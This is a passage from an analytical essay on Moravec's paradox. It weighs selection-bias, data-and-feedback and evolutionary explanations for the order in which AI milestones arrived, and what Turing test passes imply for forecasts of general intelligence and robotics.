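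That ranking matches Erdil's, but it applies the theory rather than testing it, because the scores are language models' opinions about jobs. The models' instructions also gave software debugging as an example of a task with plentiful data, and Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have influenced the results.

One result does compare the theory's parts. Schaal averaged the scores by occupation and, across 681 occupations, compared them with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of how much time a language model could save, holding several older measures constant. Data scores rose about four times as much with those ratings as human-variation scores did. This is weak evidence that data matters more than evolutionary age, because language models produced all of Schaal's scores and Eloundou and colleagues were rating tools trained on text.

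### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), arguing that nobody has tested it. A proper test would sample from all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether the two are negatively related. He thinks people who say the paradox holds are considering only tasks that AI researchers find interesting.

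Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is. Programmers solve thousands of these without attracting attention. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script, and few serious researchers attempt them. The interesting tasks are easy for only one of the two, since those easy only for people are good tests of progress and the rest make useful products.

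An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so a task's difficulty for people doesn't help predict its difficulty for AI. Suppose researchers discuss all 50 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 5 of the 25 tasks in each of the other two groups.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
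|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 discussed | 25 tasks, all discussed |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all discussed | 25 tasks, 5 discussed |

The correlation between two yes-or-no properties runs from −1 to 1. It equals the product of the two counts on one diagonal of the table minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For all 100 tasks, it is (25 × 25 − 25 × 25) / (50 × 50), or 0. For the 60 tasks that researchers discuss, every total is 30, so it is (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30), or about −0.67. Of the 30 discussed tasks that people find easy, 25 are hard for AI, so the paradox seems to hold five times out of six.

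Choosing which tasks to discuss can even reverse a real relationship. Suppose that 40 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for machines. Tasks that are hard for people then tend to be hard for machines, with a correlation of 0.6. If researchers discuss all 20 tasks that are easy for only one of the two, but only one in ten of the rest, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.43.

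The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes a similar argument. Its list of tasks that are hard for both humans and AI includes geopolitical forecasting and protein folding. Protein folding is a questionable example now that DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of most proteins well. Whether a task is hard for AI depends on the systems available at the time, so tasks can move from one group to another.

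These numbers show what selection could do, but they don't estimate what it has done. Nobody could draw a random sample of all tasks, because there is no agreed way to count them. Shaking hands could be one task or a hundred. Selection also doesn't explain why so many of the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines involve perception and movement.

Newell had offered an explanation for that six years before *Mind Children*. By his account, researchers in the late 1950s split into two groups. One used symbolic programs to work on games, theorems and puzzles. The other used networks and continuous quantities to work on recognising speech, handwriting and images. Each chose tasks that suited its tools. The symbolic group, which became the field of AI, saw recognition as intellectually shallow. Newell writes that "a myth grew up" that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and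 that the abilities people share with animals were very difficult. The separation lasted, and in 1971 a leading AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

According to Newell's history, the early contrast came partly from how researchers divided the work. That division can't be the whole explanation, because AI groups were trying to make robot programs work in the early 1970s, and those programs still took hours to find a few blocks.

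### Tests on tasks that AI researchers did not choose

Economists often pay participants in experiments to do dull work, and they have a stock of standard tasks for this. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave some of these tasks to 23 language models. On average, the models were 100% accurate at addition and 94.1% accurate at decoding letters, but they struggled to count the zeros in a display, which takes a person little thought. So far this fits the paradox, and AI researchers' interests did not determine the list of tasks.

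Many of the models also failed at Sudoku, although people find it demanding too. An ordinary Sudoku program solves a puzzle in well under a second, so Sudoku is hard for language models but not for computers in general. Counting zeros is also easy for an ordinary program if the display is a text file. Whether a task is hard for AI therefore depends on the kind of AI and the form in which it receives the task.

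METR's time horizons are the clearest evidence against the popular version of Moravec's paradox, which implies that tasks harder for people are easier for machines. METR's tasks are mostly programming, and within this one kind of work, agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer. The results don't contradict Moravec's narrower claim, because he was comparing reasoning with perception and movement, and METR's tasks involve almost no perception or movement.

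### Closed problems and quick feedback

Narayanan's alternative explanation is that some reasoning is easy for machines because it takes place in a narrow setting with a complete set of rules. He observes that the reasoning programs Moravec praised, such as STRIPS, a 1970s system that planned how to stack blocks, worked only in such settings. Reasoning outside them needs common sense, which believers in the paradox usually list among the hard things. Moravec did too, so this criticism applies mainly to later writers who say that reasoning in general is easy for computers.

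Narayanan suggests that AI's progress on a task may depend on whether anything can check the answer. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately which ones it won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate judgements on which are good. He adds that gaps in medical knowledge may limit medical reasoning by both people and machines, and he sees no role for biology in either case.

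This suggests a rival to the evolutionary theory, namely that machines master a task early when they have many examples of it done well, or can attempt it many times and get a quick, reliable score. Erdil's revision includes the part about examples, so the disagreement is partly about how much evolution adds to the explanation. The accounts often make the same predictions, so only cases where they differ can help choose between them.

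| Case | If age and selection decide | If data and feedback decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | Late | Early, once labelled photographs were plentiful | Breakthrough around 2012 |
| Typed conversation | Early as language, late as social life | Early | Passed short tests around 2025 |
| Driving | Late | Early for ordinary roads, late for rare events | Public taxi service in 2020, in chosen areas |
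| Walking on four legs | Late | Earlier than handling objects | Robots cross rubble |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Late | Late | Still unreliable |
| Programming for several hours | Early | Early | Agents often succeed |
| Office projects of similar length | Early | Late | Agents mostly fail |

### Where the two accounts disagree

Image recognition is the clearest evidence against explaining the order by the evolutionary age of each skill. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years, and people recognise objects without effort. As Narayanan points out, computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, greatly improved it around 2012 and 2013. By then researchers had more than a million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. This old skill became tractable more than ten years before machines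 passed for human in controlled conversation, which uses the more recent skill of language.

Computing hardware changed as well as data. Narayanan writes that the main ideas of deep learning existed in the 1980s, but researchers had to wait for graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. This fits a third account, which Moravec himself favoured, in which abilities arrive when computers become fast enough for them. Deep learning needed both fast chips and labelled photographs to recognise images well.

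Defenders of the evolutionary theory can reply that naming the objects in a photograph is only a small part of seeing. People also use sight to judge where to step or how to grasp a mug, and *Artificial Effort* found that language models in 2026 were still poor at a simple visual search. This is a fair point about vision as a whole, but it means that the age of vision didn't show which parts of it machines would master first, whereas the supply of labelled photographs did.

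Driving is a recent skill that relies on the very old ones of seeing and moving through space, so the evolutionary theory suggests it would be automated late. Companies can collect enormous amounts of driving data, which suggests it would be automated early, but the events that matter most for safety are rare, so data about them accumulates slowly even for a large fleet. Both accounts can therefore explain why cars drove themselves on a freeway in the 1980s and still can't go everywhere, so driving doesn't settle which is right. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) attributes the progress of the 1990s to computing power. The computers available to roboticists went from about 1 MIPS to 100 MIPS by the middle of that decade, and robots began to drive long distances fast.

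Neither theory easily explains why Waymo's public service opened in 2020, before humanlike conversation arrived. Under the evolutionary theory, conversation should have come first. The data theory might suggest the same order, since the internet was already full of text. Waymo could choose where its cars drove and employ people to help them, so its success depended on how much it could simplify the task as well as on how hard driving is.

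The difficulty of long office projects fits the data account better than the evolutionary theory. Programming and office administration are both recent, and people vary in how well they do them, so the evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect agents to be much better at either. But programmers have put a huge amount of their work online, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Records of how someone ran a six-month project are scattered across private e-mails and meetings, and whether it went well may not be clear for years. The best agents of 2026 failed most of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, although these are much shorter than the software tasks that METR found agents completing half the time. The two tests differ in other ways, including how strictly they score a result, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if clear feedback helps agents learn.

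The contrast between walking and handling objects supports the same conclusion. Simulation works well for walking and badly for grasping, so a robot can practise walking millions of times in a computer and learn quickly from its falls. That explains why walking came first, although the evolutionary age of the two skills would predict the opposite order. Erdil's condition about selection doesn't obviously resolve this, because both skills mattered a great deal to our ancestors.

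Under both the data and evolutionary accounts, robots learn to handle objects late, but for different reasons. If the data account is right, they lag because recordings of skilled movement are scarce. Under the evolutionary account, they would lag even with plentiful recordings, because engineers have not matched the design of the brain and hand. Current trials can't separate these explanations, since nobody has trained a robot on anything close to the amount of data that language models received. If robots trained on that much data still fumbled with unfamiliar objects, Erdil's argument would gain considerable support.

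The data account has a weakness too, because people often recognise useful data only afterwards. The text that made conversation possible had been accumulating online for decades while most forecasters looked elsewhere. Researchers also create data where they have decided to make progress, as with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, so the supply partly reflects the interests that Narayanan complains about. Still, before machines master a task, people can count the recordings of it and measure how quickly feedback arrives, which is easier than agreeing whether typed chat is a new skill or an old one.

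## What to infer when milestones arrive out of the expected order

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current AI systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. Within weeks, four academics argued in Nature that machines already had it, citing conversation as part of the evidence. Both sides were judging language models that could pass for human in a short chat with a stranger, and they disagreed partly about what that ability shows.

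### Proof, indicator or part of the goal

A milestone can prove that a capability exists, as Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov did for chess. It can also be a sign that other abilities are close, or be part of the goal itself. If the goal is a machine that can do every task a person can, conversation is part of that goal whenever it arrives.

When a milestone arrives out of the expected order, it loses value only as a sign of other abilities. Deep Blue still showed that a machine could beat the world chess champion, even though it could do nothing else. But anyone who had expected a champion chess program to have general intelligence had to stop treating chess as a sign of it.

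Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. A system that passes could take over the parts of jobs that consist of short conversations, or win people's trust and defraud them, even if it can't run a project or fold a shirt.

### How far a pass should move a forecast

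Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that machines will have broad human-level ability within five years. If that is true, the forecaster expects a 90% chance that a machine has already passed a conversational test. How much a pass should change the 10% depends on how likely a pass would be if broad ability were more than five years away.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely situations, broad ability is near in 100 and far off in 900. A machine passes the test in 90 of the 100. If it also passes in 2% of the 900, that adds 18 passes, so broad ability is near in 90 of the 108 situations with a pass, or 83%. If it passes in half of the 900, broad ability is near in 90 of 540, or 17%.

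| Chance of a pass when broad ability is far off | Passes with it near | Passes with it far off | Chance that it is near, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

In the last row, a machine is as likely to pass when broad ability is far off as when it is near, so a pass provides no information about how near it is.

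Kurzweil (2002) gave a reason to expect that few machines would pass the Turing test without broad ability. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, he replied to Kapor, a software entrepreneur who had bet him that no machine would pass by 2029. Kurzweil argued that even people find it harder to defend an invented life story than a real one, so a machine would have to surpass native human intelligence to pass a valid test. In San Diego, however, a paragraph of instructions was enough to give GPT-4.5 a life story that held up through five minutes of questions.

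A forecaster who doesn't know how common such passes are can learn from what else machines can do at the time. When GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in early 2025, no agent could reliably finish a week's work alone and no robot could manage an unfamiliar kitchen. These gaps are to be expected if broad ability was far off. They would be less likely if it was near, because the other abilities should already have been appearing. I assume a 30% chance of seeing the gaps in that case.

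Suppose the forecaster began by giving equal weight to the 2% and 50% assumptions. Under the 2% assumption, 27 of the 90 near situations and all 18 far ones match what happened, for a total of 45. Under the 50% assumption, 27 near and 450 far situations match, for a total of 477. Since 477 of the 522 matching situations fall under the 50% assumption, the forecaster should now be about 91% confident that passes are common without broad ability. Broad ability is near in 54 of the 522, so the chance that it is near is about 10%, the same as before the test.

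The 30% is invented, but the conclusion about passes holds for other values. Even if missing abilities were no evidence that broad ability was far off, the forecaster would be 83% confident that passes are common and would put the chance that broad ability is near at 28%.

How common these passes are also depends on the test. *A wager on the Turing test*, which sets out the rules of the bet, requires three judges and three human competitors, chosen by a committee that includes each bettor or his representative. Careless judging is less likely to explain a pass on a test like that, so a pass would be stronger evidence. A pass is also weaker evidence for someone who already expected it. By 2024, GPT-4 was passing for human in about half of its two-party games, so anyone following those results should have learned little from a three-party pass a year later.

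### Whether the test was too easy

One explanation for the unexpected order is that the Turing test was easier than the ability it stood for. Jones and Bergen come close to this view when they suggest that Turing may have seen intelligence as the biggest barrier to seeming human. Computers have since become excellent at logic and arithmetic, and people now look elsewhere for signs of humanity, as the San Diego interrogators did by making small talk.

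Critics disagreed about the test's difficulty long before any machine passed it. Some thought it too easy because people readily see minds in simple programs. But the cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that typed questions could reveal even physical differences between the candidates, so only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a person could pass. If he was right that persistent questioning would expose a machine, the interrogators in San Diego were not persistent enough.

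If the test was too easy, machines should fail when someone makes it harder. Giving interrogators more time has not made machines fail so far, in San Diego or in Finland. Interrogators who know the person being impersonated may do better, but the test with a researcher's friends was too small to settle it. Nobody has yet published a test with interrogators who have trained on feedback and are paid for being right. There is therefore good evidence that a short chat with a stranger measures less than Turing hoped, but only weak evidence that a harder typed test would still expose a machine.

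### A misjudged order of difficulty

Forecasters may have been wrong about difficulty, and even full human conversation may be easier for machines than long projects or housework. If so, machines should pass hours of hostile questioning by experts while agents still fail at long jobs and robots still drop things. If the conversation test was merely too easy, machines should fail the expert version until their other abilities catch up. Repeating the same long, adversarial tests every year, alongside measurements of agents and robots, would distinguish the two explanations.

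Forecasters made different mistakes. Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both rely on stored facts, but he doubted that one would pass the Turing test within his lifetime. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and language models passed short Turing tests in 2025. He was right about the order, but machines passed the Turing test sooner than he expected, at least in short versions. Moravec expected social interaction and manual skill to arrive together, while the machine-learning researchers' clearest mistake was expecting machines to do laundry too early.

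Kapor and Moravec both reasoned from what conversation involves in people. A person who can talk about cooking has usually stood in a kitchen, but reading about kitchens turned out to be enough for a language model to hold a short conversation. The mistaken assumption that machines would need similar experience explains more of the reversal than a lenient test does, because a lenient test can't explain why folding laundry took longer than machine-learning researchers expected.

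### Standards raised after the fact

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and Kapor published their standards for machine intelligence long before any machine passed the text version of the Turing test. People who refuse to count the San Diego result as a sign of intelligence are often accused of moving the goalposts, but neither man devised his standard in response to a language model. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed the Total Turing Test, which requires a robot to do everything people do among real objects and people, indistinguishably from them. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) added that nobody should think of the text test as something a machine could pass in an evening or at an annual contest, because Turing had meant indistinguishability over a lifetime. Kapor wrote in 2002 of "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine.

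Other people did change their minds, sometimes with good reason. A forecaster who learns that machines often pass the test without broad ability should stop using it as a sign of that ability. The complaint about moving goalposts is fair when someone replaces the standard after every success and never says what would count next, because no result could prove that person wrong. Brooks avoided this by publishing dated predictions and scoring them every year.

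### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

A Nature article from early 2026 has turned the complaint into a dispute with accusations on both sides. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, is not the Ben Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing tests.

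They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they then remove requirements that no individual person meets, such as never making mistakes or mastering every subject. They judge machines by behaviour, as people judge one another. No single test is decisive, and evidence accumulates in three tiers. The first, "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They conclude that current models have reached the expert tier.

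They think general intelligence requires neither a body nor independence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, and its comments quote the article on both points. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. The Oracle of Delphi lacked independence too, since it answered only when asked. The four also think that industry has distorted the debate by demanding perfect reliability, which companies need for profit and nobody requires of a person. On this view, it is not surprising that conversation came before unsupervised work and physical skill.

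Critics object first to the article's definition of general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that those claiming AGI has arrived changed the standard. They cite a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. That is much closer to autonomous work than to answering questions. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". In a comment at Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do but calls it biased to require the human tasks that involve movement. Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, doubts that Turing would have assumed that humans have general intelligence. Turing asked whether machines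 can think, and he used the word "intelligence" only once after his title.

The objection to judging machines by behaviour alone is more serious. Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, imagines a table that lists a good reply to every possible message. The table would converse perfectly, but only its programmers would be intelligent. He adds that shoppers rightly trust quick impressions of fruit, but would stop if they knew that skilled people had filled the shop with imitations. Similarly, knowing that a human brain produced an answer is evidence of intelligence.

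The Bayesian example applies here too, with people in place of forecasts. Someone who can chat for five minutes about her weekend can almost certainly also carry a cup and remember an errand. Few people can converse but lack those abilities, so conversation is an excellent indicator of them in people. Applying the same rule to machines assumes a connection between abilities that doesn't hold for them, since machines commonly converse without the others. This objection weakens the first tier of the Nature argument much more than the expert tier, which tests difficult reasoning directly.

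Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could ever persuade him that a machine was intelligent. No future test result could then count against his view, which is a weakness if the question is what machines can do. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) similarly argues that token prediction already explains a language model's behaviour, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to it. But we can know how developers trained a network without knowing how it reaches an answer. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system. People who reject that theory will not change their minds because of a higher score.

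Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that doing well on benchmarks doesn't show that a system is generally intelligent, even though a generally intelligent system would presumably do well on them. They give the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could do the same with new photographs, though nobody credits them with abstract reasoning. In one study, language models often agreed with human evaluators about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts in cases where people held back for lack of evidence. This difference matters a great deal to anyone planning to leave a model unsupervised. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with long tasks, but this is already less true than when they wrote it, given how fast time horizons have grown on software work.

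The choice of definition doesn't change what the machines can do. Whether or not someone accepts the Nature article's conclusion, they should expect an agent to fail most of the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-4.5 with its persona to fool most strangers.

### What one system can refute

If one ability is necessary for another, the second can't appear before the first. A single machine that mastered conversation without a body would therefore refute the claim that conversation requires a body, however surprising its other failures were.

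Harnad made a prediction of this kind in 1991, alongside his standard. He saw strong reasons to doubt that a device could pass the typed test unless it could also pass the robot version. He compared learning language from text alone to learning what words mean from a dictionary, where each definition leads only to more words. He also argued from evolution, since many species can move and handle things without language, and he knew of none that had language but couldn't do these things. But animals evolved these abilities without a library to learn from, so their history doesn't rule out a different order for machines.

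Whether GPT-4.5 refutes the embodiment claim depends on which version of the claim someone holds and whether they accept the test.

| Version of the claim | What would refute it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| A machine without a body can't pass a short typed test with ordinary judges | One controlled pass | Refuted in 2025 |
| It can't fool a smart judge determined to expose it (Kapor) | A pass against skilled, motivated interrogators | No adequate test |
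| It can't pass as a pen pal for a lifetime (Harnad) | Years of undetected correspondence | No test, and no quick one possible |
| Its words mean nothing to it without senses | No typed test could | In dispute |
| Somebody's bodily experience has to stand behind its words | A machine that learned language without human writing | Consistent with every current language model |

Kapor could answer that interrogators who mostly make small talk aren't the judges he meant. He had also written that most human knowledge, especially of physical and emotional experience, is tacit and never gets into books. The San Diego results counted against that argument, since models easily handled questions about human experiences, but the game among rock climbers supported it better. Kurzweil had accepted in 2002 that most experience is not book learning, and expected machines to have bodies and learn from direct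 contact with people. Both men overestimated how much a machine would need besides text to pass a short test.

Harnad can answer that his test lasts a lifetime, so a few minutes of chat can't meet its standard. That means nobody could refute his claim within a reasonable time, although each longer pass should make it less credible. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he responds to ChatGPT differently. He says it lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding" to connect its words with things, and he attributes part of its success to properties of language that appear only at the scale of its training. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people with bodies had already given the text its meaning.

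This last argument may well be right, but it is much weaker than the claim Harnad made in 1991. If borrowed experience is enough for conversation, a machine can converse without a body of its own, however much or little it understands.

### What the order leaves open about timing

We can't infer how long household robots will take from the fact that conversation came first, because the order would be the same whether the delay was two years or fifty. Earlier gaps were irregular. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 28 years before a machine passed a controlled three-party Turing test, the breakthrough in image recognition came about 13 years before that test, and Waymo's public taxi service came about five years before it. Someone who inferred from the chess result in 1997 that conversation must be close would have been wrong.

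The tasks AI systems haven't yet learned probably have fewer examples and slower feedback than the ones they have, because developers tended to solve tasks with plentiful examples or quick feedback first. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue on a discussion forum, disputes a common forecast and reconstructs the reasoning behind it. According to that reasoning, AI systems have recently learned to do many tasks, and although they may still do much worse at truly novel ones, research will very soon overcome this too because it has already overcome so much. The last step assumes that the remaining tasks resemble the solved ones.

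The opposite inference, that robots must be far off because they have fallen behind, is no safer. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan calls it "false comfort". People tell workers and governments not to worry about robots because the problem is hard, he writes, but they could have said the same about computer vision shortly before deep learning transformed it. He admits he could be wrong in the other direction about reasoning. But the possibility of a breakthrough doesn't make one likely in any given year, so his warning justifies wide error bars, not a particular date. He would rather governments prepare for technologies that already exist, and notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago, which left ample time to plan for displaced drivers.

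### Evidence that bears on timing

A capability's own record is the most direct evidence about when it will improve. METR's longest reliable time horizon was about twelve hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in spring 2027 if it doubles every three and a half months, or in spring 2028 if it doubles about every six and a half months. Even then, AI would succeed on only half of well-specified software tasks of that length. The estimate could be badly wrong if the trend changes, but the next year of measurements will help test it. No comparable series exists for robots handling unfamiliar objects, because the trials differ too much in their tasks and scoring to show a trend.

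When a capability has no track record, forecasters have to look at its causes. Erdil explains differences in performance between AI systems by computing power, data and algorithms. Conversation, programming and robot control use much the same chips, so cheaper computing helps all of them, and a method that works in one often spreads. Forecasters therefore have some reason to raise their estimates for robots when language models improve. But more web pages do little to supply the missing recordings of hands at work, so a surge that came mainly from text is weaker evidence of progress in robotics than one that came from better chips or learning methods. Erdil recommends combining trends with comparisons to the human brain, and thinks the comparisons are most useful for tasks that AI can't yet do at all, where they may be the only information available.

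Progress in one capability can also speed up progress in another. Trials of π0 suggested that starting a robot policy from a large model trained on images and text can help it with unfamiliar objects, though π0 also differed in other ways from the weaker systems it was compared with.

Language models could also shorten the research by writing simulators, control software and analysis code. The time saved is limited by the work they can't speed up. Suppose a good household robot is twenty years away at the current pace, and half of that time goes into building robots and recording them as they handle things. If AI made the other half ten times as fast, the project would take eleven years, and no further speedup of that half could bring it below ten.
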